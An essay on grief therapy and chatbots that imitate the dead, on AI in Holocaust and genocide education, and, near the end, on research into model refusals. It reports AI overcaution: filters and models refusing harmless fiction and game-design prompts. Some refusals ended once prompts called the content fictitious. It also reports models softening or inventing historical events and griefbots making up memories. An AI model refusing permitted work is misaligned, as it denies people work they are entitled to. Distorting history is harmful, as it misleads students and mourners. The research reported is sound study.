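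From session 5, the patient also works through a list of things they have been avoiding, such as the cemetery, a parent's letters or their own bed. Therapists look for tasks that are "challenging but doable". In one training scenario, Margie, whose baby died, first tries a task that is too easy and then one that is too hard. She agrees to sit with the baby's blanket for three minutes a day, rates her distress at 20 out of 100 and notes that nothing is happening. The next day she opens the box of baby clothes and sorts through all of it. Her rating reaches 90 to 100, and she stops the exercises for the rest of the week.

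### Speaking for the dead

The other exercise is an imagined conversation with the dead person. It comes in the last six sessions, when the patient has usually recounted the death several times. By then the patient has also filled in questionnaires about their memories, first the happy ones and later the dead person's annoying traits and what the patient doesn't miss.

The patient closes their eyes and imagines being with the dead person shortly after the death and being able to talk to them. The patient asks or says whatever they want, then answers as the dead person. This lasts 10 to 15 minutes, with a distress rating before and after, and about ten minutes of discussion follows.

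The widower might tell his wife that he should have stayed at the hospital that night. Then he has to answer as her. He may find that she would have forgiven him, either at once or after being cross, and the answer comes from his own knowledge of her rather than from the therapist. A chatbot that plays the wife does this half of the exercise for him.

### What the trials found

In its first trials, Shear's group compared the treatment with interpersonal psychotherapy, a talking therapy that works well for depression. The second trial included 151 older adults who had been bereaved for 3.2 years on average. According to Medical Xpress (2014), 70.5 percent of patients responded to Shear's treatment, compared with 32 percent for interpersonal psychotherapy. MDedge reports that the response rates held six months later.

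Shear, Reynolds and colleagues (2016) recruited 395 adults in four American cities through advertising and referrals for *Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief*. Everyone took either an antidepressant or a placebo, and half of each group also had the grief treatment. Assessors who didn't know who had the treatment rated each patient's progress. Among patients on the placebo, 82.5 percent of those who had the treatment were much or very much improved after 20 weeks, compared with 54.8 percent of those who didn't. The antidepressant didn't significantly improve grief, though it eased depression in patients who also had the treatment.

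In the comparison group, 54.8 percent of patients improved a good deal without the painful exercises. They saw a clinician who explained grief, monitored their symptoms and encouraged them to return to normal activities, but who was not allowed to use exposure. The other group had 16 additional therapy sessions, so the exercises may not account for the whole difference.

The painful work doesn't seem to have made patients suicidal. More than half of the participants had wished to be dead at some point since the loss, although the researchers excluded anyone whose suicidal plans required a hospital stay. Among patients taking a placebo, 6.7 percent of those who had the treatment reported suicidal thoughts by week 20, against 19 percent of those who didn't have it. One participant died by suicide, and the study team and an ethics board judged the death unrelated to the research. About three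 quarters of the patients assigned to the treatment completed all 16 sessions.

Shear's team designed the treatment and ran these trials, so results from other groups are important. Richard Bryant and colleagues in Sydney assigned 50 patients to grief-focused cognitive behavioural therapy and 50 to mindfulness-based therapy. Psychiatric News' *CBT More Effective Than Mindfulness for Prolonged Grief Symptoms Over Time* (2024) reports that symptoms improved in both groups by the end of treatment, but the grief-focused group was doing better six months later. Bryant's group also warned that 15 to 25 percent of patients decline such therapy and that 17 to 50 percent may not respond to it.

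*Grief-Specific Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs Present-Centered Therapy* (Rosner, Rau and colleagues, 2025) compared grief-focused therapy with therapy for patients' current problems in Germany, with 106 patients in each group. Grief-focused therapy did better immediately after treatment, but HealthDay (2024) reports that both groups had improved greatly by the follow-up. *Group Vs Individual Grief-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Older Adults* (Komischke, Boelen and colleagues, 2026) found group therapy no worse than individual therapy after six months. Grief-focused therapy therefore has good support, but gentler treatments also help many people.

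### How much pain is useful

The dual process model, which Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed in 1999, guides much of this work. In their view, mourners move back and forth between facing the loss, such as by crying over photographs, and getting on with life, such as by learning to do the household accounts. They also need time off from both, and they run into trouble when they get stuck on one side. Shear's sessions follow the same pattern, starting with the story of the death and then turning to the patient's plans and goals.

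Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman set out the idea of continuing bonds in a 1996 book. They argued that people often keep a changed relationship with the dead and that this can help, whereas many therapists had believed that a healthy mourner eventually detaches. Twenty years after her father's death, for example, a daughter may still ask herself what he would advise.

Under both ideas, the widower could go on talking to his wife, and more pain is not considered better. They differ on whether comfort can become a problem. In the dual process model, comfort gives him a rest from grief, but if he spends every evening that way, he may never face the loss. The idea of continuing bonds includes no such limit, since a bond can comfort someone for decades without harm.

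Shear's course teaches that death changes a relationship without ending it, and that the sense of connection grows stronger once memory reflects the reality of the death. It also describes how the feeling that the dead person might reappear gives some relief at first but eventually adds to the longing. That is a reasonable worry about a chatbot that answers as the dead person every night, though the course was not written with chatbots in mind.

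### Help with a letter or a eulogy

A request for a letter or a eulogy is the easiest of these to defend, because the writing ends, the mourner decides what is true, and nobody pretends that the dead person is replying.

Some evidence also suggests that writing helps. *A rapid review of the evidence for online interventions for bereavement support* describes a trial with 58 adults bereaved by suicide. They completed ten writing assignments over five weeks, including a supportive letter about guilt, anger or shame to a friend with the same loss. Their grief symptoms fell more than those of a waiting-list group, and the improvement lasted for a year. *Therapist-Assisted Web-Based Intervention for Prolonged Grief Disorder After Cancer Bereavement* was a similar trial with 87 people. Average grief scores fell from 39.0 to 27.5 out of 76 in the writing group and from 36.9 to 36.0 in the waiting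 group, according to *Nursing Interventions in Primary Care for the Management of Maladaptive Grief*.

In both programmes, participants had professional support and wrote the letters themselves. If a model writes the widower's letter for him, he may get a better letter but miss whatever good the writing would have done. This matters less for a eulogy, because he has to read it to other people on Thursday and may just need a draft.

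The likelier problem is that a model will soften what a grieving person wants to say. In workshops run by Taylor and colleagues, GPT-4 made a deliberately cool letter much warmer. A daughter whose father drank may want his eulogy to admit it, and if a model writes that he "lived life to the full" instead, it removes the part she found hardest to write. A model could instead borrow from Shear's questionnaires and ask what she loved about him, what annoyed her and what she doesn't miss.

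### One imagined conversation

The case for a single guided conversation is that Shear's treatment includes one and that many mourners have things they never got to say. But Shear's patients have a therapist with them, have usually had ten sessions already, and speak the dead person's part themselves.

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) came closest to observing such a conversation with an AI. They recruited 16 bereaved people aged 22 to 50 through social media and personal referrals, all willing to try talking to a simulation. Each participant described a dead relative or friend, then chatted for about 20 minutes with each of two simulations. GPT-4 wrote as the dead person in one ("I miss you") and about them in the other, like a family archivist. A researcher checked every message before sending it, and a second researcher stayed on camera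 throughout.

Most participants liked the experience, and they usually found the first-person version closer and more moving. One woman said she was "getting the closure I needed so bad". Another felt that her grandmother had kept a childhood promise to visit her after death. She thanked the simulation and wrote, "I'd like for you to come to me again."

Participants cared less about the facts than about whether the words sounded right. One man couldn't get back into the conversation after his simulated stepfather got the background right but used a greeting the real stepfather would never have used. Some mourners preferred more distance. One woman chose the third-person version because it felt less like an impersonation, and found the other version "almost too real".

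Switching to the third person did little to stop people treating the simulation as the person they had lost, though a designer might hope it would remind them that the person isn't there. Several participants began addressing the third-person version as "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself.

Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) introduced the results as positive, which fairly describes how people felt on the day. But Manning and colleagues did not measure grief before or afterwards, and they had no comparison group. A model could also stay closer to Shear's exercise by letting the widower speak both parts, asking him what he wants to tell his wife and then what he thinks she would answer. That version seems safer because he can't mistake the model's words for hers, though Manning's study did not test it.

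### Griefbots without an ending

A griefbot is a chatbot made to talk like a particular dead person, usually for as long as the mourner wants. Startups build them from emails, photographs and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age.'* (Beauchemin, July 2026) reported a survey in which most Canadians said they would not use a griefbot to cope with losing their partner.

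For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a simulation of a dead person for at least a month, and some for two years. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so a rule that covered only specialised grief products would have missed most of this group.

The users said they found comfort in the simulations. When one woman told a friend about her grandfather's death, the friend said, "What's done is done, you have to move forward." The chatbot was always available, and she could return to the subject as often as she wanted. Another woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother would be better off dead. She said that talking to the simulation felt like being forgiven, although she knew it wasn't real.

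Their memories also changed. One woman said she was gradually forgetting how stern her father had been, because she didn't want him to be like that. Shear's questionnaires, by contrast, include questions about the dead person's faults as well as their virtues. When another woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph, the chatbot replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf. The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten the event or the chatbot had made it up. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) reports that the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward has since named this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion".

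The chatbot has nothing to check its story against, and the grandmother can no longer correct it. People also misremember and embellish, and families pass on stories that never happened, but a relative who tells a doubtful story was usually there or knows someone who was.

Li and Lan recruited their participants on social media sites where people discuss digital mourning, and excluded anyone who had used a griefbot for less than a month. Their study therefore leaves out people who found a griefbot upsetting and stopped after a week. The two interview studies also provide little evidence about cases like the widower's. Of their 42 participants, 23 talked to a simulated grandparent and one to a simulated boyfriend, but none talked to a simulated husband or wife.

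### Consolation that comes too quickly

The friend who said "What's done is done" probably meant well, and a model's reply to the widower's confession, "She knew how much you loved her," is probably meant to comfort him too. But both replies end the conversation when he wants to talk about having left the hospital early, and they give him the impression that the listener would prefer a more pleasant subject. Shear's course teaches therapists that people with prolonged grief need someone to witness their pain without trying to fix it.

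Forgiveness can help. In an analysis of the first trial of Shear's treatment, summarised in the Center for Prolonged Grief's *Publications*, resolving guilt was one of the two main ways the treatment seemed to work. The analysis covered only patients who finished treatment, so it may not apply to those who dropped out. But patients in that treatment examine their guilt before they let it go. A griefbot that forgives everything at once gives the widower no reason to think his wife would have forgiven him, and he may ask again the next night. One of Manning's participants feared that her brother, who was still asking why someone had done this to him, could get addicted to questioning a simulation because "no answer would ever be enough". Such repeated questioning resembles the reassurance-seeking that exposure therapists try to stop in OCD.

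Comfort still has a place. Someone who wants a kind word in the first weeks after a death should get one, and Shear's therapists plan something pleasant at the end of each painful session. But comfort doesn't help mourners if it keeps them from saying what they came to say. A model can avoid this by asking about the death before offering comfort, for example by asking what happened at the hospital.

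### Facing the death or avoiding it

Supporters of griefbots argue that a simulated voice helps people face a death. Some users raise subjects with it that they have avoided for years or that nobody else will listen to. A message from one simulated grandmother acknowledged her death, saying that she wished to hug her granddaughter but could do so only "in emptiness", and apologised. The granddaughter, overcome with grief, replied that she was sorry.

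Critics argue that the simulated voice helps people avoid their loss. *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* describes mourners as painfully torn between acknowledging a loss and denying it, and argues that these chatbots can harm their well-being. For example, in Li and Lan's interviews, one man shared new photographs of his village with his simulated grandfather and described this as continuing the relationship, as if his grandfather were still alive. Another man attributed his simulated uncle's memory lapses to the uncle's advanced age.

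When a griefbot's reply contradicted a real memory, it could remind users that they were talking to software. More capable models may make fewer of these errors, and losing those reminders could make griefbots worse for some mourners.

The supporters and critics may be describing different uses of the same chatbot. Time spent talking about the dead person doesn't show whether a user is facing the loss, since someone can spend every evening with a simulated wife and still avoid the fact that she died. The user's life outside the chat is a better guide. If a widower can now go into his wife's room, visit her grave and have dinner with his daughter, the chatbot may be helping him face the loss. It may be helping him avoid the loss if he hurries home from dinner to tell the simulation about it. Li and Lan draw a similar line, and worry most about users who can't disengage or who persistently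 avoid the reality of the loss.

The argument so far rests on plausible mechanisms. The trials described above measured grief but did not involve griefbots, and the two interview studies of people who used simulations did not measure grief outcomes. Li and Lan call the long-term clinical effects unclear.

Researchers could use an existing questionnaire to test whether griefbots help people grieve. Shear and colleagues used it to measure avoidance, which fell more in patients who had the grief treatment. A trial could randomly assign mourners to a griefbot, to an imagined conversation in which they speak both parts, or to ordinary support, and give them all the same questionnaire. It would need to follow them for at least six months, because in Bryant's trial both therapies had helped by the end of treatment and the advantage of the grief-focused one appeared later. Mourners who feel better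 straight after talking to a griefbot therefore can't yet tell whether it has helped them grieve.

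## Teaching and remembering atrocity

Unlike a widower using a simulation of his wife, a sixteen-year-old learning about a massacre has no memories to check the material against. The student depends on the documents, photographs and testimony that a teacher brings to class, and may never find out if someone made one of them up. Memorial educators, who work in museums, schools and former camps, want the truth about an atrocity to disturb students, but not to overwhelm them so badly that they stop learning. They also object to teachers who use the dead as props to shock a class.

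Most of the guidance below concerns the Holocaust, in which Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered six million Jews. The reasons for this guidance come mainly from educators' experience rather than experiments.

### When to show a graphic image

The Georgia Commission on the Holocaust's *Guidelines for Teaching About the Holocaust* reproduces the advice of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The museum tells teachers to use graphic material only as far as the lesson requires, and to teach a topic another way rather than skip it when the pictures are too graphic. For example, a teacher could replace a photograph of a mass grave with a letter from someone who lived in the town. The students would still learn about the killing, which a softened lesson might leave out.

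The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body with 35 member countries, argues in its 2019 recommendations that pictures chosen to shock degrade the people in them, can reinforce a stereotype of Jews as victims, and can hurt students who have been through trauma. In IHRA's view, a teacher can cover the Holocaust well without any graphic photographs or film.

The Nazis took many of the surviving photographs. A picture of prisoners lined up to be shot may show them as the killers wanted to see them, and a textbook that prints it without comment can humiliate the prisoners again. IHRA doesn't rule such pictures out, but it wants teachers to explain who took them and why.

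Educators at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, add that students learn little about people from pictures of their corpses. "Meaning is not gleaned from piles of bodies or statistics," says Shulamit Imber of Yad Vashem in the Holocaust Centre of New Zealand's *Teaching the Holocaust*. Feldman (2009), in *Teaching the Holocaust*, describes Yad Vashem's alternative, which includes a lesson about Abrasha Weinrib, chief doctor of the Vilna ghetto hospital, where medicine was running out in 1942. Weinrib could save it for the patients most likely to recover or give everyone too little. He called together three doctors, a rabbi and a lawyer to debate the choice. The story contains no gore, but students who take it seriously have to think about which patients would go without.

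A focus on dignity can also soften the history. The US museum warns that very few non-Jews helped to rescue Jews, so a course full of rescue stories gives a false picture. Yad Vashem's approach carries a similar risk because it ends with survivors rebuilding their lives, although two out of three European Jews did not survive.

### Safely in, safely out

Educators who follow Yad Vashem's approach talk about bringing students "safely in" and "safely out" of the subject. *Safely In, Safely Out* (2018), from Echoes & Reflections, a teaching programme partnered with Yad Vashem, gives an example. The teacher writes "catastrophe" on the board, and students list natural and human catastrophes. They discuss who might study the human ones and what those people would want to know. Before students leave for the day, the teacher gives them time to work through what they have learned. One suggested prompt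 is a remark by the survivor Anton Mason: "We are free, but how will we live our lives without our families?"

Leading students safely out of a lesson on atrocity means giving them time and other people to talk to. It doesn't require a hopeful ending, and Mason's question doesn't comfort anyone. Shear's grief therapists likewise let patients finish a painful exercise before helping them put it aside. A model misapplies this principle if it ends every lesson plan with an uplifting paragraph or interrupts the testimony to reassure the class.

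Yad Vashem also fits the material to students' ages. The Lookstein Center's *Teaching the Holocaust* (2009) describes its "spiral" model, in which young children start with family bonds and empathy for one person, and older students return to the subject in more depth. Richler-Friedman, in *Teaching About Trauma Without Traumatizing*, relates this approach to developmental psychology and recommends it for primary schools. The updated recommendations that IHRA's members adopted in December 2025 include advice on pupils aged 10 to 12. Their lead writer, Paula Cowan, says in Tes' *How to teach about the Holocaust in the digital age* (2026) that teachers should consider pupils' maturity, emotional readiness and language. An AI model needs the students' ages to follow this advice.

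### Why educators warn against role-play

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum calls simulations of the Holocaust "pedagogically unsound", however carefully the teacher prepares them. An example is having students pretend to live in a ghetto for an hour so that they understand it better. Students often forget the purpose of the lesson, and they may leave thinking they now know what it was like to suffer in the Holocaust, or even to take part in it.

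IHRA also warns that some students look for comparisons in their own lives and end up trivialising the history. Others get excited by the power and "glamour" of the Nazis, or become morbidly fascinated by the victims' suffering. Role-play can also be very stressful for students whose own lives or family histories include violence. IHRA prefers exercises in which students take the role of an observer, such as a journalist in a neutral country writing about the persecution of the Jews. It also wants teachers to discuss any role-play with the class afterwards.

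Chatbots make it very easy to do the kind of exercise that educators discourage. A student can ask one to play a camp guard, with no teacher to discuss it with afterwards. A gore filter might not flag the conversation, since the guard could be polite throughout. Educators would object anyway, because the guard is invented and the student would come away with a false sense of having met a real one.

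IHRA still wants students to study the killers' motives in depth, including greed, fear and peer pressure, and warns against dismissing them as "inhuman monsters". In its words, "Understanding is not condoning." Novelists defend their villains in much the same way, but they can invent a killer's thoughts, whereas IHRA sends students to orders, letters and biographies. The teacher who wants to set a perpetrator's order beside a survivor's testimony would be following IHRA's recommendations.

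IHRA also accepts fiction as a supplement if it respects the facts. It criticises *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a popular novel about a friendship across a camp fence, for giving students false impressions of victims, perpetrators and the camps. Cowan says teachers often have to "unteach" what pupils learned from it. A moving story by an AI model could mislead pupils in the same way, and without a well-known title, teachers might not know to correct it.

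### Rwanda, Cambodia and the Roma

OJMCHE's *Guidelines for Teaching about Genocide* (2020), from a Jewish museum and Holocaust education centre in Oregon, adapts the US museum's advice to other genocides. That advice includes using precise language and avoiding generalisations such as "all Germans were collaborators". Lessons on Rwanda need the same care, because the Hutu extremists who murdered hundreds of thousands of Tutsi in 1994 also killed Hutu who opposed them. Teaching that "the Hutu" killed "the Tutsi" therefore leaves out the Hutu victims and blames people who refused to take part.

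OJMCHE warns teachers not to treat the legal definition of genocide as final. Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word, wanted the United Nations convention to protect political groups, but it does not. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge killed huge numbers of people as supposed class or political enemies, and most of the victims belonged to the same ethnic group as their killers. A model that applied the legal definition mechanically might tell a student that most of these deaths were not genocide and stop there. OJMCHE would have the class discuss why the definition protects some groups and not others.

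IHRA published separate recommendations on the genocide of the Roma in February 2026, according to Heidelberg University's *IHRA Recommendations Teaching and Learning About the Nazi Persecution of the Roma* (2026). People who distort this history often portray the Roma as criminals who deserved persecution. A police file that calls a murdered man a "habitual criminal" is a real document, but students need to know that the police who wrote it were helping to persecute him.

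### What violent images do to viewers

Research gives some support to educators' caution about graphic images, although most of it concerns news rather than lessons. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Alison Holman, Dana Rose Garfin and Roxane Cohen Silver surveyed 4,675 American adults for *Media's Role in Broadcasting Acute Stress Following the Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014). People who followed the coverage for six or more hours a day in the first week reported more acute stress than people directly exposed to the bombing.

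In *Media Exposure to Mass Violence Events Can Fuel a Cycle of Distress* (2019), Rebecca Thompson and colleagues followed more than 4,000 people for three years after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. People who had consumed more coverage of the bombing had more trauma symptoms six months later, and those with more symptoms worried more about future violence. The people who worried more then consumed more coverage of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting, and people who consumed more of it reported more stress.

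Neither study assigned people to watch the news, so some of the link may exist because frightened people watch more of it. The Boston viewers were also following an attack that had just happened in their own country, with the bombers still at large for several days. A student who spends an hour on a massacre from 1942 with a teacher in the room is in a very different position. In the study by Kimble and colleagues, distress from reading about assault mostly passed within two days, but written fiction may affect people less than photographs of real bodies.

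The news studies therefore don't show that a single graphic photograph harms a class. They give more reason to worry about repetition, such as a student spending the evening generating images of executions with AI. They also don't measure learning, so they can't show whether a shocking photograph teaches history better than a letter does.

### Invented photographs and life stories

An invented photograph in a history lesson takes the place of evidence, whereas a horror story is meant to be invented, and a patient listening to an exposure script knows that its events never happened. A student moved by a picture of a child behind barbed wire has learned nothing about a real child if the one in the picture never existed. Students who discover that a photograph was invented may start to doubt real ones too, which is what Holocaust deniers want.

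On 13 January 2026, memorials, archives and museums published an open letter about AI-generated images of the Holocaust. The first signatories included the memorials at Buchenwald, Bergen-Belsen and Ravensbrück and the Jewish Museum Berlin, according to *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen*, an article in the Swiss Jewish weekly *Tachles*. They objected to made-up scenes of camps and liberations circulating on social media as historical photographs. They asked platforms to act consistently against such posts, label AI-generated content and stop the accounts behind it from earning advertising money.

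*AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (Possin, 2026) examines what these fakes depict. Possin collected 100 Facebook posts between early June and early August, focusing on the Neuengamme concentration camp near Hamburg. Facebook had labelled only 34 percent of the posts as AI-generated, and only 16 percent of the videos. Nearly all the accounts wrote for English speakers. The still images mostly imitated historical photographs, while the videos looked more like feature films.

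Most of the posts told hopeful or heroic stories of liberation and solidarity, so a fake can soften history as well as invent it. A viewer who sees a dozen kind guards and joyful rescues may come to think Neuengamme was less brutal than it was, even if no post denies that people died there. Possin also found that the posts borrowed memorials' methods, such as focusing on one person's fate and adding a long historical text. His sample is small and concentrates on one camp, so the percentages may not hold for Facebook as a whole.

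Some posts use the names of real survivors. In August 2026, Summers checked several of them for the Australian news agency AAP in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*. One post about Peter Kraus, a retired doctor, included a supposed photograph of him at the age of eight. "It is made up, but not totally," Kraus told AAP. He said the boy in the photograph didn't look like him and wasn't wearing his glasses. The post also got his year and country of birth wrong and wrongly placed him at Auschwitz. His family's train was diverted on the way there after a bombing destroyed a bridge.

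The mixture makes such posts hard to catch, because a reader who looks up Kraus will find that he is a real person. Kraus could correct his own story, but Olga Horak, who survived five camps, died in 2024, so her grandson had to say that the girl in another post was not her. AAP also used AI tools from Meta and Google to identify some images as generated, but such tools can make mistakes, so the families' answers are better evidence.

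Other generated posts are openly hateful. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, examined 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026 for its report *AI-Generated Antisemitism*. Holocaust-related hate speech made up 21.5 percent of them, often as mockery rather than denial. The posts that stayed online tended to be less explicit, and some used disclaimers such as "for educational purposes" as a pretext, though a teacher might honestly label a lesson the same way.

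Archives are trying to make real documents easier to verify. Tachles reported in October 2026 that the German government and Google's charitable arm are giving a total of €400,000 to the Global Authentic Memory Initiative. An archive attaches a digital fingerprint, a time stamp and its signature to each scan so that anyone can check whether the file has changed. This can show that a photograph is the one the archive holds, but it doesn't remove fakes from Facebook, and millions of real family photographs will never be signed.

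### Recorded witnesses and generated ones

The last Holocaust survivors are dying, and museums want students to be able to question them after their deaths. For a project called Dimensions in Testimony, the Shoah Foundation in the United States filmed survivors answering long lists of questions. When a student asks something, software picks the recorded answer that fits best. It can misunderstand the question or pick the wrong clip, but the survivor said every word in the recording. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) describes how this works for Eva Kor, who survived medical experiments at Auschwitz and recorded her answers three years before her death in 2019. If no answer fits, the software plays a clip of Kor asking the student to rephrase the question or saying that she has no comment.

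A generated avatar could rephrase a survivor's testimony and answer any new question in a synthetic version of the survivor's voice. Kozlovski and Makhortykh see this as promising but take the dangers seriously. Kor became known for publicly forgiving the Nazis, which other survivors found controversial. If a student asked her avatar whether Rwandans should forgive the people who murdered their families, it might say yes, even though Kor's decision to forgive those who had wronged her does not show what she thought others should do. Kozlovski and Makhortykh compare such an avatar to a dybbuk, a spirit in Jewish folklore that enters a person's body and speaks through it.

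The Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD) set off a dispute in 2026 by presenting an AI version of Jeanette Wolff, a Holocaust survivor who sat in the German parliament. The writer Ginsburg (2026) attacked the AI version that June in a article for the newspaper Die Zeit, *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*. He describes an elderly woman who sits stiffly, with twitching fingers, and calmly introduces herself as someone who lost almost her whole family. A caption to the article contrasts the real Wolff, a woman full of contradictions, with a clone that produces fashionable phrases.

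Wolff died in 1976, so she could not have consented to the avatar. Even if everything it says about her life is correct, students can't learn from it how she chose her words, where she hesitated or what she refused to discuss. Historians study these features of recorded testimony, but an avatar makes them up. The avatar also speaks for a political party, which may be tempted to attribute opinions to her that suit its present needs.

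Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that an avatar could say "I" only when quoting the survivor and introduce anything else with a disclaimer. For instance, Kor's avatar might say that she did not work in a particular part of the camp, then report what another prisoner said about it. This is better than unmarked invention, but the disclaimer would be a sentence Kor never spoke. Manning and colleagues found that mourners soon treated even a third-person simulation as the dead relative, so students might also forget which words were real.

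### What AI could do for access

Defenders of AI-generated witnesses point out that students can't interrupt a recording to ask what a word means, and that many survivors were never filmed. Kozlovski and Makhortykh argue that AI could turn those survivors' written accounts into speech or video, bring less famous survivors to students' attention, and reduce the graphic detail for young children. They add that once no survivors are left, the choice will no longer be between an avatar and a living person.

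Students will still be able to choose a recording or a letter. Yael Richler-Friedman, who works at Yad Vashem and co-chaired the team that updated IHRA's recommendations, told The Jerusalem Post that students need to develop real empathy "rather than its digital simulations". She does not reject digital tools, but wants educators to judge each one by whether it preserves the victims' dignity, avoids manipulating students and resists distortion.

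The better argument for AI is that it could help people find sources. Makhortykh (2026), in *The Mnemonic Paradox*, observes that archives have put more good material online than ever, but search engines and social media don't necessarily show it to people. In a 2025 survey, 18.6 percent of American respondents and 12.7 percent of German ones said they had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. A chatbot that gives people a complete answer leaves them little reason to visit an archive. But Makhortykh argues that developers could design one to send people there, or give it high-quality historical sources to teach from.

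A model could be a great help to a teacher planning a lesson on a massacre. It could find the order for the killings in one archive and a survivor's account in another, translate both and explain the military abbreviations. It wouldn't have to write in the voice of a killer or a survivor to do any of this. The teacher would need links to the originals, because a model can also invent a plausible order.

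Even AI work on genuine documents can lose part of what they convey. Yael Hacohen of Tel Aviv University tested this on the last messages of three Holocaust victims, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Использование ИИ может привести к потерям при архивировании свидетельств жертв Холокоста* (2026). She cleaned up the images, ran them through handwriting recognition software and had Anthropic's model Claude translate and describe them. One message was a scrap of cloth on which a young man from Amsterdam had drawn his prison cell and added captions. Someone smuggled it to his mother in the collar of a shirt sent out for washing. A transcript of the captions leaves out the cloth and the drawings, so readers can't see how he showed his mother where he was living. Hacohen recommends keeping each transcript linked to the object and marking every doubtful reading. Three messages are too few to establish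 how often this problem arises, but her advice takes little effort to follow.

### How models blur the record

Models can also make the opposite mistake and describe real atrocities too vaguely. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on 500 contested events. For each event, they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one, meaning a version that governments or political movements had promoted to distort the facts. They then asked the models to write about the event in 11 formats, such as a textbook chapter or a commemorative speech, and had three other models judge which account each reply resembled.

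When requests were neutral, between 10.6 and 31.6 percent of replies failed to match the factual account, depending on the model. Few of these replies endorsed the revisionist version outright. Many softened the event or left out its worst facts, and others treated both versions as equally valid. For GPT-4.1-mini, softening accounted for 54.5 percent of the failures, or roughly 6 percent of all its replies. As an example of softening, Ortu and colleagues cite a genocide described as "population displacement during conflict".

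That phrase resembles the language of many perpetrators. IHRA asks teachers to explain that "Final Solution" was a Nazi euphemism for murder. A model that softens its wording to spare students' feelings may repeat the killers' vocabulary, so the teacher should check whether the lesson still makes clear who killed whom.

Museum labels, social media posts, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had the most failures, while textbook chapters and fact checks had some of the fewest. Asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, the model wrote a moving account of a dam bursting. The real event was an explosion of nuclear waste at Kyshtym. The request never named Kyshtym, which partly explains the mistake, but the model could have asked which accident the user meant instead of inventing one.

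The percentages are rough. No professional historians helped write the accounts or judge the replies, and human raters checked only 30 replies, agreeing with the AI judges on 86 percent of them. A debate is supposed to present both sides, so some of the debate "failures" may be models following instructions. The models tested are weaker than the best ones available now. The scoring had no separate category for refusals, so the results don't show how often models withheld history altogether.

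The same models usually complied when someone asked directly for the revisionist version, and between 80.7 and 96.9 percent of those replies did not match the facts. A model can therefore avoid describing a massacre plainly and still write a speech denying it. A filter that detects violence may flag an honest account of the massacre but miss the denial, which often contains no violence.

AI models may be least accurate about less famous atrocities. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) compared how three early chatbots, Bard, Bing Chat and ChatGPT, handled wartime atrocities in Ukraine. Bard and ChatGPT accurately answered about 70 percent of general questions in English about the Holocaust, but did worse on particular episodes, especially little-known ones. Answers about atrocities against Ukrainians tended to be the least accurate. Current models are far more capable, so the 70 percent figure is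 out of date. But a model still has fewer sources to learn from when a massacre destroyed a village that few people had written about, and a teacher covering that massacre may have no textbook to check the model's answers against.

Filters for hate speech can also remove the historical record of it. When YouTube introduced stricter hate speech rules in June 2019, it took down the channel of Scott Allsop, a history teacher who had uploaded archive footage about the Nazis for students, including hateful speeches by Nazis. YouTube later restored the channel. A filter that applied the same logic to a lesson would block a perpetrator's order for a massacre because the order is hateful, even though it may be the best evidence of who planned the killing.

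## What AI models now do with such requests, and what softening costs

Artists and clinicians say that a mild answer can ruin a story or set back a treatment, though people who argue for caution often treat it as harmless. Since 2024, researchers have learned a good deal about how often models refuse, soften and interrupt, but they know much less about what happens to people afterwards.

### Refusals in fiction

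Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024) describes a study of the 100 most-watched shows on IMDb, including *Game of Thrones* and *Stranger Things*. The researchers ran scripts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter with 11 categories of prohibited content. It flagged 69 percent of the real scripts, including scripts from half of the PG-rated shows tested. Violence triggered the filter very often, so crime and horror shows were especially likely to be flagged.

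A flag does not always lead to a refusal, and some of the flags may have been reasonable. The list included *13 Reasons Why*, which some researchers still suspect of harming vulnerable viewers. Flagging so many shows that parents let their children watch is harder to defend. The filter flagged only about 20 percent of the scripts that ChatGPT wrote from episode summaries. ChatGPT probably made some scenes milder before the filter checked them, since its scripts were less likely to include sexual content.

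In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians who tried writing with AI, one participant could not get any dark jokes because the model "sort of thought I was going to commit suicide".

Newer models refuse harmless requests much less often. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), older tests of needless refusal are now nearly useless for comparing them. On a harder set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a filter blocked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 17.4 percent, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent. The prompts were not specifically about fiction, but if fiction follows the same pattern, retraining the model to handle novelists' requests better would fix only about a quarter of the refusals, because the filter causes the rest.

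The same research shows that refusal rates can mislead when they are measured by searching replies for stock phrases of refusal, a common shortcut. On a mixture of harmless, harmful and controversial prompts, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 percent, while judging the outcomes gave 20.9 percent, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. The search undercounted refusals by Opus 5, which refused in a more conversational tone.

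*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026), the most recent test involving fiction, covers 20 kinds of task from the design of interactive stories, such as dialogue trees, puzzles and maps. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital, a familiar setting for a horror game. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would not answer four harmless prompts, two of them for puzzles, because its safeguards wrongly flagged them as dangerous cyber content. Some refusals ended when the researchers tried again, and others when they added that the content was fictitious.

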